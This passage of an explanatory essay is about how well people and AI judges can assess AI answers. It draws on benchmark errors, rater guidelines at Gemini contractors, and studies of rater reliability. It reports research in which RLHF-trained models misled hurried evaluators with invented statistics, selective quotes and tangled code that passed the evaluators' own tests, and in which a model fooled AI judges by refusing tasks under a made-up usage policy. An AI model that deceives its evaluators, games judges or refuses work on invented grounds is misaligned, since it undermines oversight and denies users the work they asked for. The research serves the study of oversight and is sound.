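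The most thorough repair of the exam so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation separately, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. Disagreement between models and the official answer had helped questions get into the exam, but *HLE-Verified* treated it as a reason to check them again. Alibaba's own experts made the final decisions.

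They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the questions that seemed fixable, and the company's experts chose or combined these repairs to produce 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 were left as "uncertain".

This doesn't mean that nearly three-quarters of the official answers were wrong. Some of the revised questions had errors only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others had faulty notation. The checkers also preferred to exclude a sound question rather than risk including a bad one, as Overseer B did in the earlier example.

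Their tests of AI models allow a rough estimate of how many questions had errors that affected scores. The corrections raised the score of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, by 9.95 points across all text-only questions and by 38.04 points on those with a revised wording or answer. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones made up about 26% of the total (9.95 ÷ 38.04). The estimate is similar for most of the other models tested. Some of the changes only clarified the wording, so this estimate is not a count of wrong answers.

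The models suggested possible corrections to the questions, which could also have inflated these gains. Alibaba makes some of the models that the researchers then tested. If the experts sometimes accepted a common but mistaken answer from the models, the models' scores would have risen because the revised answers matched their mistakes. Experts who hadn't seen any model's answer could test this by solving a random sample of the revised questions.

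One correction shows how hard it can be to say who is right. The question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft the next words for the first to accept or reject. It asked what share of the drafts to expect the first model to accept if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than 100%, because a computer chip can produce slightly different numbers when it does the two jobs. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, since in theory identical models give every word the same probability. The theory is right, but an engineer who ran the test might see a slightly lower figure. The question's author probably had real practical knowledge but didn't make clear whether the question was about theory or practice.

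The checkers couldn't judge many of the "uncertain" questions. The repair work covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so many questions in the humanities and engineering stayed unresolved. But each uncertain question has a label for the expertise it needs, unlike a page that Wikipedia patrollers skip, so the next overseer has a much better starting point than "unsure" alone.

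### What wrong answers do to the scores

Wrong official answers can make models look overconfident as well as less accurate. A model that is 95% sure of a correct answer appears badly calibrated if the official answer is wrong. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error (lower is better) fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. The original exam paper presented high calibration errors as evidence that models fail to recognise their limits. That was probably partly true, but some of the apparent failure came from errors in the exam.

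The errors did less damage to comparisons when every model scored poorly than they do as models get close to answering all the sound questions. Suppose 15% of the official answers are wrong and no model gives those wrong answers. A model that gets 90% of the sound questions right will score 76.5%, and one that gets 98% right will score 83.3%. The second model makes a fifth as many mistakes on the sound questions, but its recorded error rate is more than two-thirds of the first model's.

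Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on HLE-Diamond, another version of the exam. A ranking between two models this strong could depend on a few disputed answers, so evaluators should check the questions on which the models differ before treating a narrow lead as real.

In the example with 15% wrong answers, a model that answered every sound question correctly would score 85%. A higher score would mean the model had matched some of the wrong answers, either by making the same mistakes as the question writers or by memorising the published answers. The organisers' private questions can help distinguish these two causes, because a model that had memorised the public answers should do noticeably worse on questions it had never seen.

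## Gemini raters told not to skip unfamiliar prompts

Google pays outside companies to have people rate answers from Gemini, its family of AI models. A rater typically reads a prompt and two answers, picks the better one, and scores both for truthfulness and other qualities. In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch reported that raters at one contractor, GlobalLogic, could no longer skip prompts on subjects they didn't know. So the example of a layperson comparing two answers about heart drugs is close to a real case.

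### Who rates the answers

GlobalLogic has generalist raters and "super raters", some of whom are specialists. But a super rater isn't necessarily an expert in the subject of a prompt. Fraizer (2025) describes Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25 super raters, who joined in May 2023 after almost ten years working in elementary schools. The recruiter who contacted him was looking for teachers. A teacher may be good at spotting a confusing explanation but probably can't tell whether two heart drugs interact.

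Raters often have little time as well. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a Bloomberg investigation into the people who rated Bard, Gemini's predecessor. They worked for two other contractors, earned as little as $14 an hour, and sometimes had three minutes for a task. Futurism summarises interviews that GlobalLogic raters gave the Guardian in 2025. The raters described tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines, and some had to check answers on subjects they had no expertise in, such as astrophysics and medicine. One said they had no idea how anyone used their work. Raters who talk to journalists may be unhappier than most, so these accounts can't show how common the problems are.

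### What changed in December 2024

The old guidelines told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question that reaches someone with no scientific background. Under the new guidelines, quoted by Engadget, raters "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They were told to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping a task was to "increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

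In Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters do many kinds of tasks across many Google products and give useful feedback on style, format and other factors as well as content. She said the ratings do not directly affect Google's algorithms, but in aggregate help the company measure how well its systems are working.

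Google also told Engadget that the new wording shouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only the parts they understood, such as the formatting. It pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week, which tests whether answers are detailed enough and accurately reflect the material supplied with the question. This test is useful when a user uploads a prescribing guideline and asks about it, but less useful for the heart-drug question, which comes with no guideline to check the answer against.

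Ratings can also affect a model indirectly. If Google compares two versions of Gemini and releases the one with better ratings, the raters' mistakes help determine which version people use. Google neither confirmed nor ruled this out in its reply.

### What has to happen to the note

There is a good case for the new rule, because any careful reader can tell whether an answer follows the instructions, contradicts itself or hides its main point under too many headings. A rater who skips the prompt provides none of this information. Skipped prompts can also pile up, as skipped items do on Wikipedia. If Google then measured Gemini only on the prompts that raters felt able to judge, it would know least about the model's answers on specialised subjects.

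The rule works only if a rater's note about lacking expertise changes how Google uses the rating. Suppose Google collects 100 comparisons between an accurate answer about heart drugs and an inaccurate but more confident one. Ten come from raters with medical training, who choose the accurate answer 90% of the time. The other 90 come from untrained raters, who choose it 45% of the time because they like the confident wording. If Google ignores the notes, the accurate answer wins 49.5% of the comparisons on average, and the two answers look about equally good. If Google uses the notes to set aside the untrained raters' verdicts on accuracy, the accurate answer wins 90% on average, though only ten comparisons remain. Google can still use all 100 ratings to assess formatting.

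Raters therefore have to specify in the note which scores it affects. If a rater writes only "I don't know cardiology", the software can't determine whether to discard the truthfulness score, the overall choice or both. The overall choice is the hardest to salvage because it combines the rater's views on accuracy and presentation. A better form would let raters mark truthfulness as "unable to judge" and then send that part of the task to someone with the right knowledge. This would improve on skipping because the next rater would know what to check. But like skipping on Wikipedia, it would depend on people noticing what they don't know. Google's replies do not explain what the company does with the notes.

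### Can people rate only the parts they understand?

Google's defence assumes that raters can judge one quality of an answer without being influenced by its other qualities. An experiment by Hosking and colleagues partly supports this. They sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant but no more likely to contain false statements. The instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request, but crowdworkers still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers, while their judgments of formatting and repetition didn't change. Raters may therefore be able to give useful scores for format, as Google argues, while their scores for truthfulness partly reflect a general impression of the answer.

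The errors in the same researchers' test of confident wording are also worryingly large. The table gives the share of answers that crowdworkers and the researchers marked as containing a factual error.

| Hidden instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so their percentages are rough, but the gap for authoritative answers is too large to dismiss.

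It isn't clear that lack of knowledge caused this gap, because the experiment didn't compare people who knew a subject with people who didn't. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, which don't usually require a specialist. The instructions also told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically made over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes on a pair. They may have missed errors because they were in a hurry.

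Hosking and colleagues also asked a separate group to rate the overall quality of answers by the standards they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered these ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. An overall rating may therefore be a poor measure of accuracy even when the rater is familiar with the subject.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a study of machine translation, comes closer to testing what happens when raters lack expertise. Crowd workers and professional translators rated English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations, some by people and some by the best systems of 2020. Both groups used the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect meaning and grammar, and could see the original text and the rest of the document.

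| English to German | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human translation reworded as much as possible | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Highest-rated machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Lowest-rated machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The professionals rated the best human translation more than a point better than the best machine translation, while the crowd workers saw little difference between them. The crowd also ranked the reworded human translation below the best machine translation, but the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because those are easier to rate. If so, the crowd was using closeness to the original wording as a surface cue. For Chinese to English, the crowd gave its top score to a machine translation, while the professionals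 ranked both human translations above all the machine ones.

All the raters were native speakers of the language they were reading, so the crowd workers could tell whether a translation read well. A separate group of professionals classified each error in the translations as major or minor. In the German translations, 24% of the accuracy errors were major, compared with about 2% of the fluency errors. Someone who judged only fluency would have missed most of the serious problems.

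The translators' marks also allowed a finer comparison between systems. Each major error usually took five points off a translation's score and each minor error one, while a passage too garbled to analyse took off 25. The resulting rankings mostly matched those from the first group of professionals, who had used the simple scale, but differed greatly from the official rankings in the 2020 competition that had produced the translations. For Chinese to English, where the competition had used crowd workers, the correlation with the official rankings was negative. Most of the automatic scoring programs tested matched the professionals' ratings more closely than the competition's human ratings did. A good automatic check may therefore be more useful than an unqualified rater when no qualified one is available.

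Expert ratings take more work to collect. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking would need about 950 detailed ratings per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English. They could reduce this work by having translators rate three consecutive sentences from each of many documents, instead of long passages from a few.

This is good evidence that non-experts can produce a misleading ranking, but the study did not isolate the effect of expertise. Each passage got three professional ratings and only one crowd rating, and the two groups may also have differed in pay and motivation. But more crowd ratings wouldn't have removed a shared preference for literal translations.

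Professionals also disagree with one another. The two groups of translators agreed well about which systems were best, but much less about individual passages. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication experts each made 1,050 judgments about conversations that call for empathy, and they sometimes reasonably disagreed. The researchers therefore used the experts' agreement with each other as the benchmark for how well crowds and models agreed with them, rather than treating the experts' answers as the truth. This is a fairer test when there is no single right answer, though it can't detect a mistake that all the experts share.

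### Do raters have a real reason for their choice?

An experiment on "choice blindness", the failure to notice that someone has swapped your choice for another, suggests that asking raters to explain their choices would be a weak way for Google to identify those who didn't understand an answer.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online participants to compare 20 pairs of short AI answers each. After some choices, participants saw the answer they had picked and explained why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their selection. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 participants missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer about why people call Lucifer the "morning star". When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it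 as specific and accurate.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 91% of the choices were meaningless. Wu also sorted the explanations by which answer they described:

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Gave only vague praise | 35.5% |

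The people in the second row may have had a good reason and typed it without rereading the page. The 21% who defended the answer they had rejected are the strongest evidence of invented reasons. The vague praise is harder to interpret, because someone can have a real preference and still write "good response" to finish the task. Ordinary rating tasks also often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap much easier to spot.

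Wu didn't vary how much participants knew about the subjects, so the experiment can't show whether unfamiliarity makes choice blindness worse. It does suggest that a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a rater has checked an answer. Mistaken choices could also be hard to detect later. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels used to train a reward model, the model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

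People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant. Survey researchers have long studied these answers, which they call "non-attitudes". Ghafouri and colleagues cite research in which adding a "don't know" option to surveys dramatically changed the distribution of answers. The old Gemini guidelines gave raters a similar option, and the new ones mostly removed it.

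To look for non-attitudes in AI ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues searched for cases where a person had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 pairs of ratings that differed by at least 15 points and classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, using their own judgment of whether the rater could plausibly have had a real opinion. The 57% applies only to these inconsistent pairs, not to all ratings.

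Their best-known result is that filtering raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It comes from a different dataset of harm ratings, and the figure is probably too high. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict on whether it was harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published figure is close to the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150.

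Some of those changes may also reflect strictness instead of reliability, since the more consistent raters gave higher harm scores. The analysis didn't compare raters who knew a subject with raters who didn't. It found that age, education, politics and other personal characteristics hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company can't easily screen out inconsistent raters when hiring and would have to repeat some questions to find them.

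### Raters from different cultures

Some rating tasks have no answer that an expert could look up. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive English social media comments were. Each person rated 40 comments and typically took 13 minutes, or about 20 seconds per comment. Each comment received ratings from at least three people in each of eight world regions.

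Participants could also choose "I do not understand this message", which makes this one of the few rating studies to record abstentions. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose this option for about 6% of the comments, compared with 3% in the Arab countries and 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. This is surprising because the comments were in English and many concerned American arguments. All the participants said they read English well, but some may have been less willing to admit confusion. Others may have understood every word but missed a reference that an American would have noticed. The study can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows why a low rate of skipping is not good evidence that raters understand the material.

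Raters in different regions sometimes disagreed. Most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, while most raters in the other four regions did not. The researchers chose this example because the disagreement between regions was so strong. With as few as three raters per region, one person could have changed a region's majority view.

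Choosing raters by region wouldn't have removed most of the disagreement. Raters from the same region agreed only slightly more than raters from different regions. Agreement was low in every region, partly because the researchers had deliberately included many comments that earlier raters had disagreed about. Davani and colleagues caution against treating any culture's labels as more correct than another's, or assuming that each region needs its own moderation policy.

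*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) found similar disagreements among native Arabic speakers who rated whether AI answers were culturally appropriate. In each of the 50 most disputed cases, at least one rater gave the lowest score, 1, and at least one gave the highest, 5. The raters almost always had coherent reasons but applied different standards. Because the researchers examined only the most disputed cases, these results don't show how often native speakers disagree.

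A native speaker can explain a phrase to a moderator who doesn't know the dialect, but may not be able to settle whether an answer is appropriate. Raters should therefore record whether they didn't understand an answer or understood it and objected. Someone with more knowledge can help a rater who didn't understand. If the rater objected, the company has to decide whose standards to apply, or record the disagreement instead of reducing it to a majority vote.

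### Hiring specialists

Contractors have also recruited academics to help train Gemini. The Christian Science Monitor interviewed Mariangela Mihai, an assistant professor of anthropology who began this work with high hopes. Mihai and others said recruiters had misled them about it. The newspaper reports that about 90 contractors were involved, many of which competed for contracts with GlobalLogic. One interviewee said recruiters were desperate for labour because they burned people out quickly.

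High turnover makes it harder to keep people with rare knowledge. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, cites media reports that in September 2025 GlobalLogic fired workers who had been improving Gemini. SOMO doesn't say how many of them were specialists.

Hiring specialists also helps only if they receive prompts in their own fields, since a cardiologist may know little about kinship in rural Romania. To match prompts with specialists, a contractor needs a record of what each rater knows and what each prompt requires. GlobalLogic could get some of this information from the notes its raters now have to write, if its software uses the notes to find another rater.

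## Timed evaluators and models trained to win their approval

Raters can misjudge answers even when the model was never trained on their ratings, and RLHF can add to the problem. If hurried raters approve certain kinds of wrong answer, training can make those kinds more common, and the same raters will then make more mistakes.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by giving people limited time to judge models' answers from before and after RLHF. Researchers often cite the study, but critics have since found serious faults in how the models were trained.

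### Three ways to score an answer

In reinforcement learning, a reward is the score a model is trained to increase. Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds. True correctness is what developers want, but establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit. Human approval is the verdict of one person with limited time. The trained proxy is an automatic score that imitates human approval, and it is the only one the model receives during training.

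| Reward | Reading questions | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | The answer matches the choice of three to five people who had no time limit | The program passes every test, 34 on average |
| Human approval | Someone with three minutes thinks the answer is right | Someone with ten minutes thinks the program is right |
| Trained proxy | A reward model gives the answer a high score | The program passes the two simplest tests |

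Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list fails when all the numbers are negative. It would pass two simple tests with positive numbers, and a hurried student might approve it, but the full set of tests would expose the fault.

Human approval and the proxy score can also differ. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier model that earned high automatic scores for summaries that people could barely read. Such failures do limited harm because anyone who looks at the output will reject it. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained only on the proxy would also fool people.

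### Three minutes for a 5,000-token passage

The reading questions came from the QuALITY dataset, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,800 words or 15 minutes of ordinary reading. For each question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. An evaluator who could see the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

Wen and colleagues used the freelance site Upwork to hire 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a trial round they kept 35, dropping people who were very inaccurate or simply agreed with the model. Ten students with Python experience evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code on their own tests.

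Wen and colleagues used two small models from 2023, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One was specific to the task and fitted to people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY passages. The other was general and fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers.

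The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This proxy later correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

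Each setup used 250 questions. Evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice.

| | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
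| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, and in the general-reward setup it fell by 1.8 points, according to figures reproduced in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The false-approval rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so an easier or harder mix of questions can't explain the increase. An error rate of 58.5% is also worse than chance, since each reading question had only two possible answers.

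The evaluators don't seem to have become lazier. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after RLHF. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators in each setup made more errors after training, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

Wen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models directly on true correctness, and had people judge 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less than they had under the proxy rewards. This suggests that flaws in the proxies caused the larger increase.

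### What the models learned to do

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its inventions became more convincing. Evaluators had often dismissed the earlier ones as irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model also quoted real sentences selectively, which is harder to catch because the quotations are accurate. Its arguments were more consistent too. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

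The programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. In one case, the original program passed 58.1% of the full tests and the trained model's program passed only 32.6%. The original was clearly laid out, so evaluators spotted a missing condition by reading it. They couldn't follow the trained model's tangled code, so they wrote three tests, all of which passed. The trained model's faulty programs generally had fewer helper functions, more complicated branching, and fewer of the obvious slips that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

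On reading questions, evaluators became more likely to be 100% confident that a wrong answer was correct, so they would have seen no reason to escalate it. But in the comparison with models trained on true correctness, weak explanations often led evaluators to choose "unsure".

Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with RLHF.

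### Why a useful cue stops working

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, and an evaluator approves any answer that contains a supporting quotation.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a quotation | 30 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Wrong answers with a quotation | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Chance that an answer with a quotation is right | 75% | 51% |
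| Answers approved | 40 | 92 |
| Wrong verdicts | 30 | 48 |

Before training, a quotation is a sensible cue that an answer is correct. Training rewards the model for including one, and adding a quotation to a wrong answer is much easier than finding the right answer. The evaluator still applies the same rule, but it now barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Approval more than doubles while correctness stays at 50%.

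Training would do less damage to a cue that is hard to produce with a wrong answer. For example, a program that passes 34 varied tests is probably correct, and a model rewarded for passing them has to write better programs.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a formula for how far training can push such a trait. In an idealised version of the last stage of RLHF, the chance that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x is proportional to:

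(original chance of y) × e^(β·r(x, y))

Here r is the reward model's score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose 20% of the original model's answers contain a quotation, and the reward model gives them one point more than the rest. Training raises that share to 65% with β = 2 and to 93% with β = 4.

Even a small bias can grow this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of a shift in raters' preference from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a difference of 0.12 in the reward model's scores. At β = 10, a trait with that advantage would go from appearing in half of all answers to appearing in 77%.

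The formula also implies that a trait can spread even if it lowers the average score. Under strong pressure, a few answers with extremely high scores outweigh many mediocre ones. So a developer who checks only whether invented quotations raise the reward model's score on average could miss the few that raise it a lot.

The same researchers tested the idea on users' mistaken beliefs. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more likely to endorse the mistake on questions where endorsing answers had scored higher, but less likely on the rest, so optimisation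 can improve accuracy when the reward model scores accurate answers higher.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

A rating error is exploitable if it depends on something the model can recognise in a question or change in its answer. The model can learn a pattern if raters approve wrong answers because they contain quotations, but not if a rater approves one accidentally.

Reward models stay fairly accurate even when many of their training labels are random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced varying shares of the labels in a training set with random ones and measured how often the resulting reward model preferred the better of two answers. The model was right 80% of the time when a quarter of the labels were random and 76% when half were. Its accuracy fell close to chance, at 53%, only when all the labels were random.

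In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) traced both kinds of error into the trained model. In 814 training runs, models with seven or eight billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" half a point.

One grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of all possible wrong answers. After the model was trained, the grader accepted about 84% of its wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorised which ones earned points. This did not carry over to new questions, where the grader accepted 35–36% of the model's wrong answers, as expected by chance.

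Errors about one type of question spread much further. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia, that Llama 3.1 already answered correctly. A strict AI judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of the new questions about such capitals that it had got right before, though it still answered questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

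To check that those few verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance set them by hand in a copy of another judge's decisions. Llama refused 31% of the new former-capital questions when none of the 12 answers were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all 12 were. A majority vote of five AI judges didn't prevent the loss, because the judges had the same doubt. The model's overall accuracy and abstention rate didn't reveal the loss.

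The graders in these experiments were programs, and the half point for "I don't know" encouraged refusal. But the result suggests that if raters reject answers in an unfamiliar domain whenever they feel unsure, a model may learn to avoid the whole domain, including the parts it knows well. It also suggests that sending even a dozen answers to a specialist could help a lot if those answers make up most of the training data on that subject.

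When developers know which cue raters favour, they can try to correct for it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced reward models' biases towards several such cues to the training data, and added comparisons in which the answer with the cue loses. This method can't correct for a cue that nobody has identified.

### The model couldn't see most of the passage

The most serious criticism of Wen and colleagues' experiment comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the study, but when they re-ran its code, they found that the reading model, after training, gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of the questions.

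The cause was in the code, which cut the text given to the model during reinforcement learning to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 88% didn't contain enough information to answer the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage. The model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether it had, so training could improve little except how plausible the argument sounded.

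Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward setup, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original model's had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

This shows that the original result doesn't describe RLHF in general, although the paper's phrase "standard RLHF pipeline" suggests it does. It doesn't show that the repaired model misled nobody, because Chandna and colleagues had no human evaluators and couldn't measure whether the remaining 28% of answers had become more convincing. They also changed several things at once. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the proxy rose, so the choice of model or the new instructions must also have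 mattered. Their definition of reward hacking requires correctness to fall, so it excludes flat correctness with rising approval, which was most of what Wen and colleagues had reported.

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They added that common training software also shortens texts. They described the experiment as a "model organism", meaning an example built to study a problem. One reader objected that their paper had presented its setup as natural. The objection is fair, since the paper contrasts its own "innocuous practices" with other researchers' rigged ones and doesn't mention the missing text.

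Still, a judge who can't consult the source is a reasonable stand-in for an overseer in an unfamiliar domain, such as the layperson comparing two answers about heart drugs. Hiding the passage from the model is harder to defend, because developers normally want their model to have the information it needs. The reading results are therefore best taken as showing what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has access to the truth.

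The programming result has held up better. The code also shortened about a third of the programming tasks and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not re-run the programming experiment, but they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Time pressure, missing knowledge and pay

The evaluators in the experiment lacked time more than knowledge. They could read English and write Python, and most would probably have made far fewer mistakes with an hour per question. Wen and colleagues didn't compare more and less capable evaluators, and list this as a limitation. People who don't know a subject might be easier to mislead, because they couldn't recognise an invented statistic even with more time. Or they might distrust everything and reject sound answers more often.

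The payments also discouraged students from answering "unsure". A correct verdict on a program earned $9 with 100% confidence and $4 with 75% confidence. A wrong verdict earned $1 with 100% confidence and $2 with 75%, and "unsure" earned $2. A student who thought a program had an even chance of being right would therefore expect $5 for claiming 100% confidence, $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted to discourage "unsure", and warn against treating the stated confidence as true probabilities.

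The payment scheme can't explain why errors increased, because it was the same before and after training. But it probably raised the number of false approvals in both conditions. Overseers who could pass a doubtful program to someone else without penalty might have approved fewer faulty programs.

### Did the effect hold in newer models?

Newer models still learn to exploit AI judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then trained Llama 3.1 and two Qwen models to score well with the smaller judges. When these judges scored answers immediately, the scores they gave kept rising while the gold-standard scores began to fall.

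When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the gold-standard scores rose too, but this was because the trained Llama model had learned to refuse the request, claim that it violated an invented usage policy, and add a note calling the refusal appropriate. This fooled the gold-standard judge even though its instructions included a rule against such tricks. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred the Llama model to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. A person who asked for a story and got a refusal would notice at once, so this is evidence only about AI judges.

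*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied how RLHF changes a model's language. After training, more than 80% of answers got the top rating. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading someone with true statements). But an increase in misleading language doesn't show that people judged the answers less accurately.

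*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a widely used model, in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on feedback from users rather than from paid raters. Users may like flattery for its own sake and, unlike raters, have no instructions to look for mistakes.

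Newer models can persuade people when asked to. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), quiz takers followed Claude's suggestions more often than those of humans paid to persuade them, whether the suggested answer was right or wrong. The experiment did not test how RLHF affects this ability.

So the mechanism holds for newer models with AI judges, but none of these studies repeated Wen and colleagues' central test, in which people with a time limit judge the same model before and after RLHF. Researchers could repeat it with a current model, the full passages and two groups of evaluators, one familiar with the subject and one not.

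Rewarding only correct answers wouldn't necessarily make the evaluators' job easier. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, with rewards based on a program that checked only the final answer. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

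The researchers then tried rewarding solutions that were both correct and convincing to a much smaller model, the verifier. They also had the large model write wrong solutions meant to fool the verifier, and trained the verifier on these to make it harder to fool. After several rounds, the large model solved many more problems than it had before any training, and people could judge its honest solutions about as well as they could at the start. It was still less accurate than the version trained only on final answers. The method requires known correct answers for training, which developers often lack in the domains where overseers most need help.

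## Debate and AI critique as help for judges who lack the knowledge

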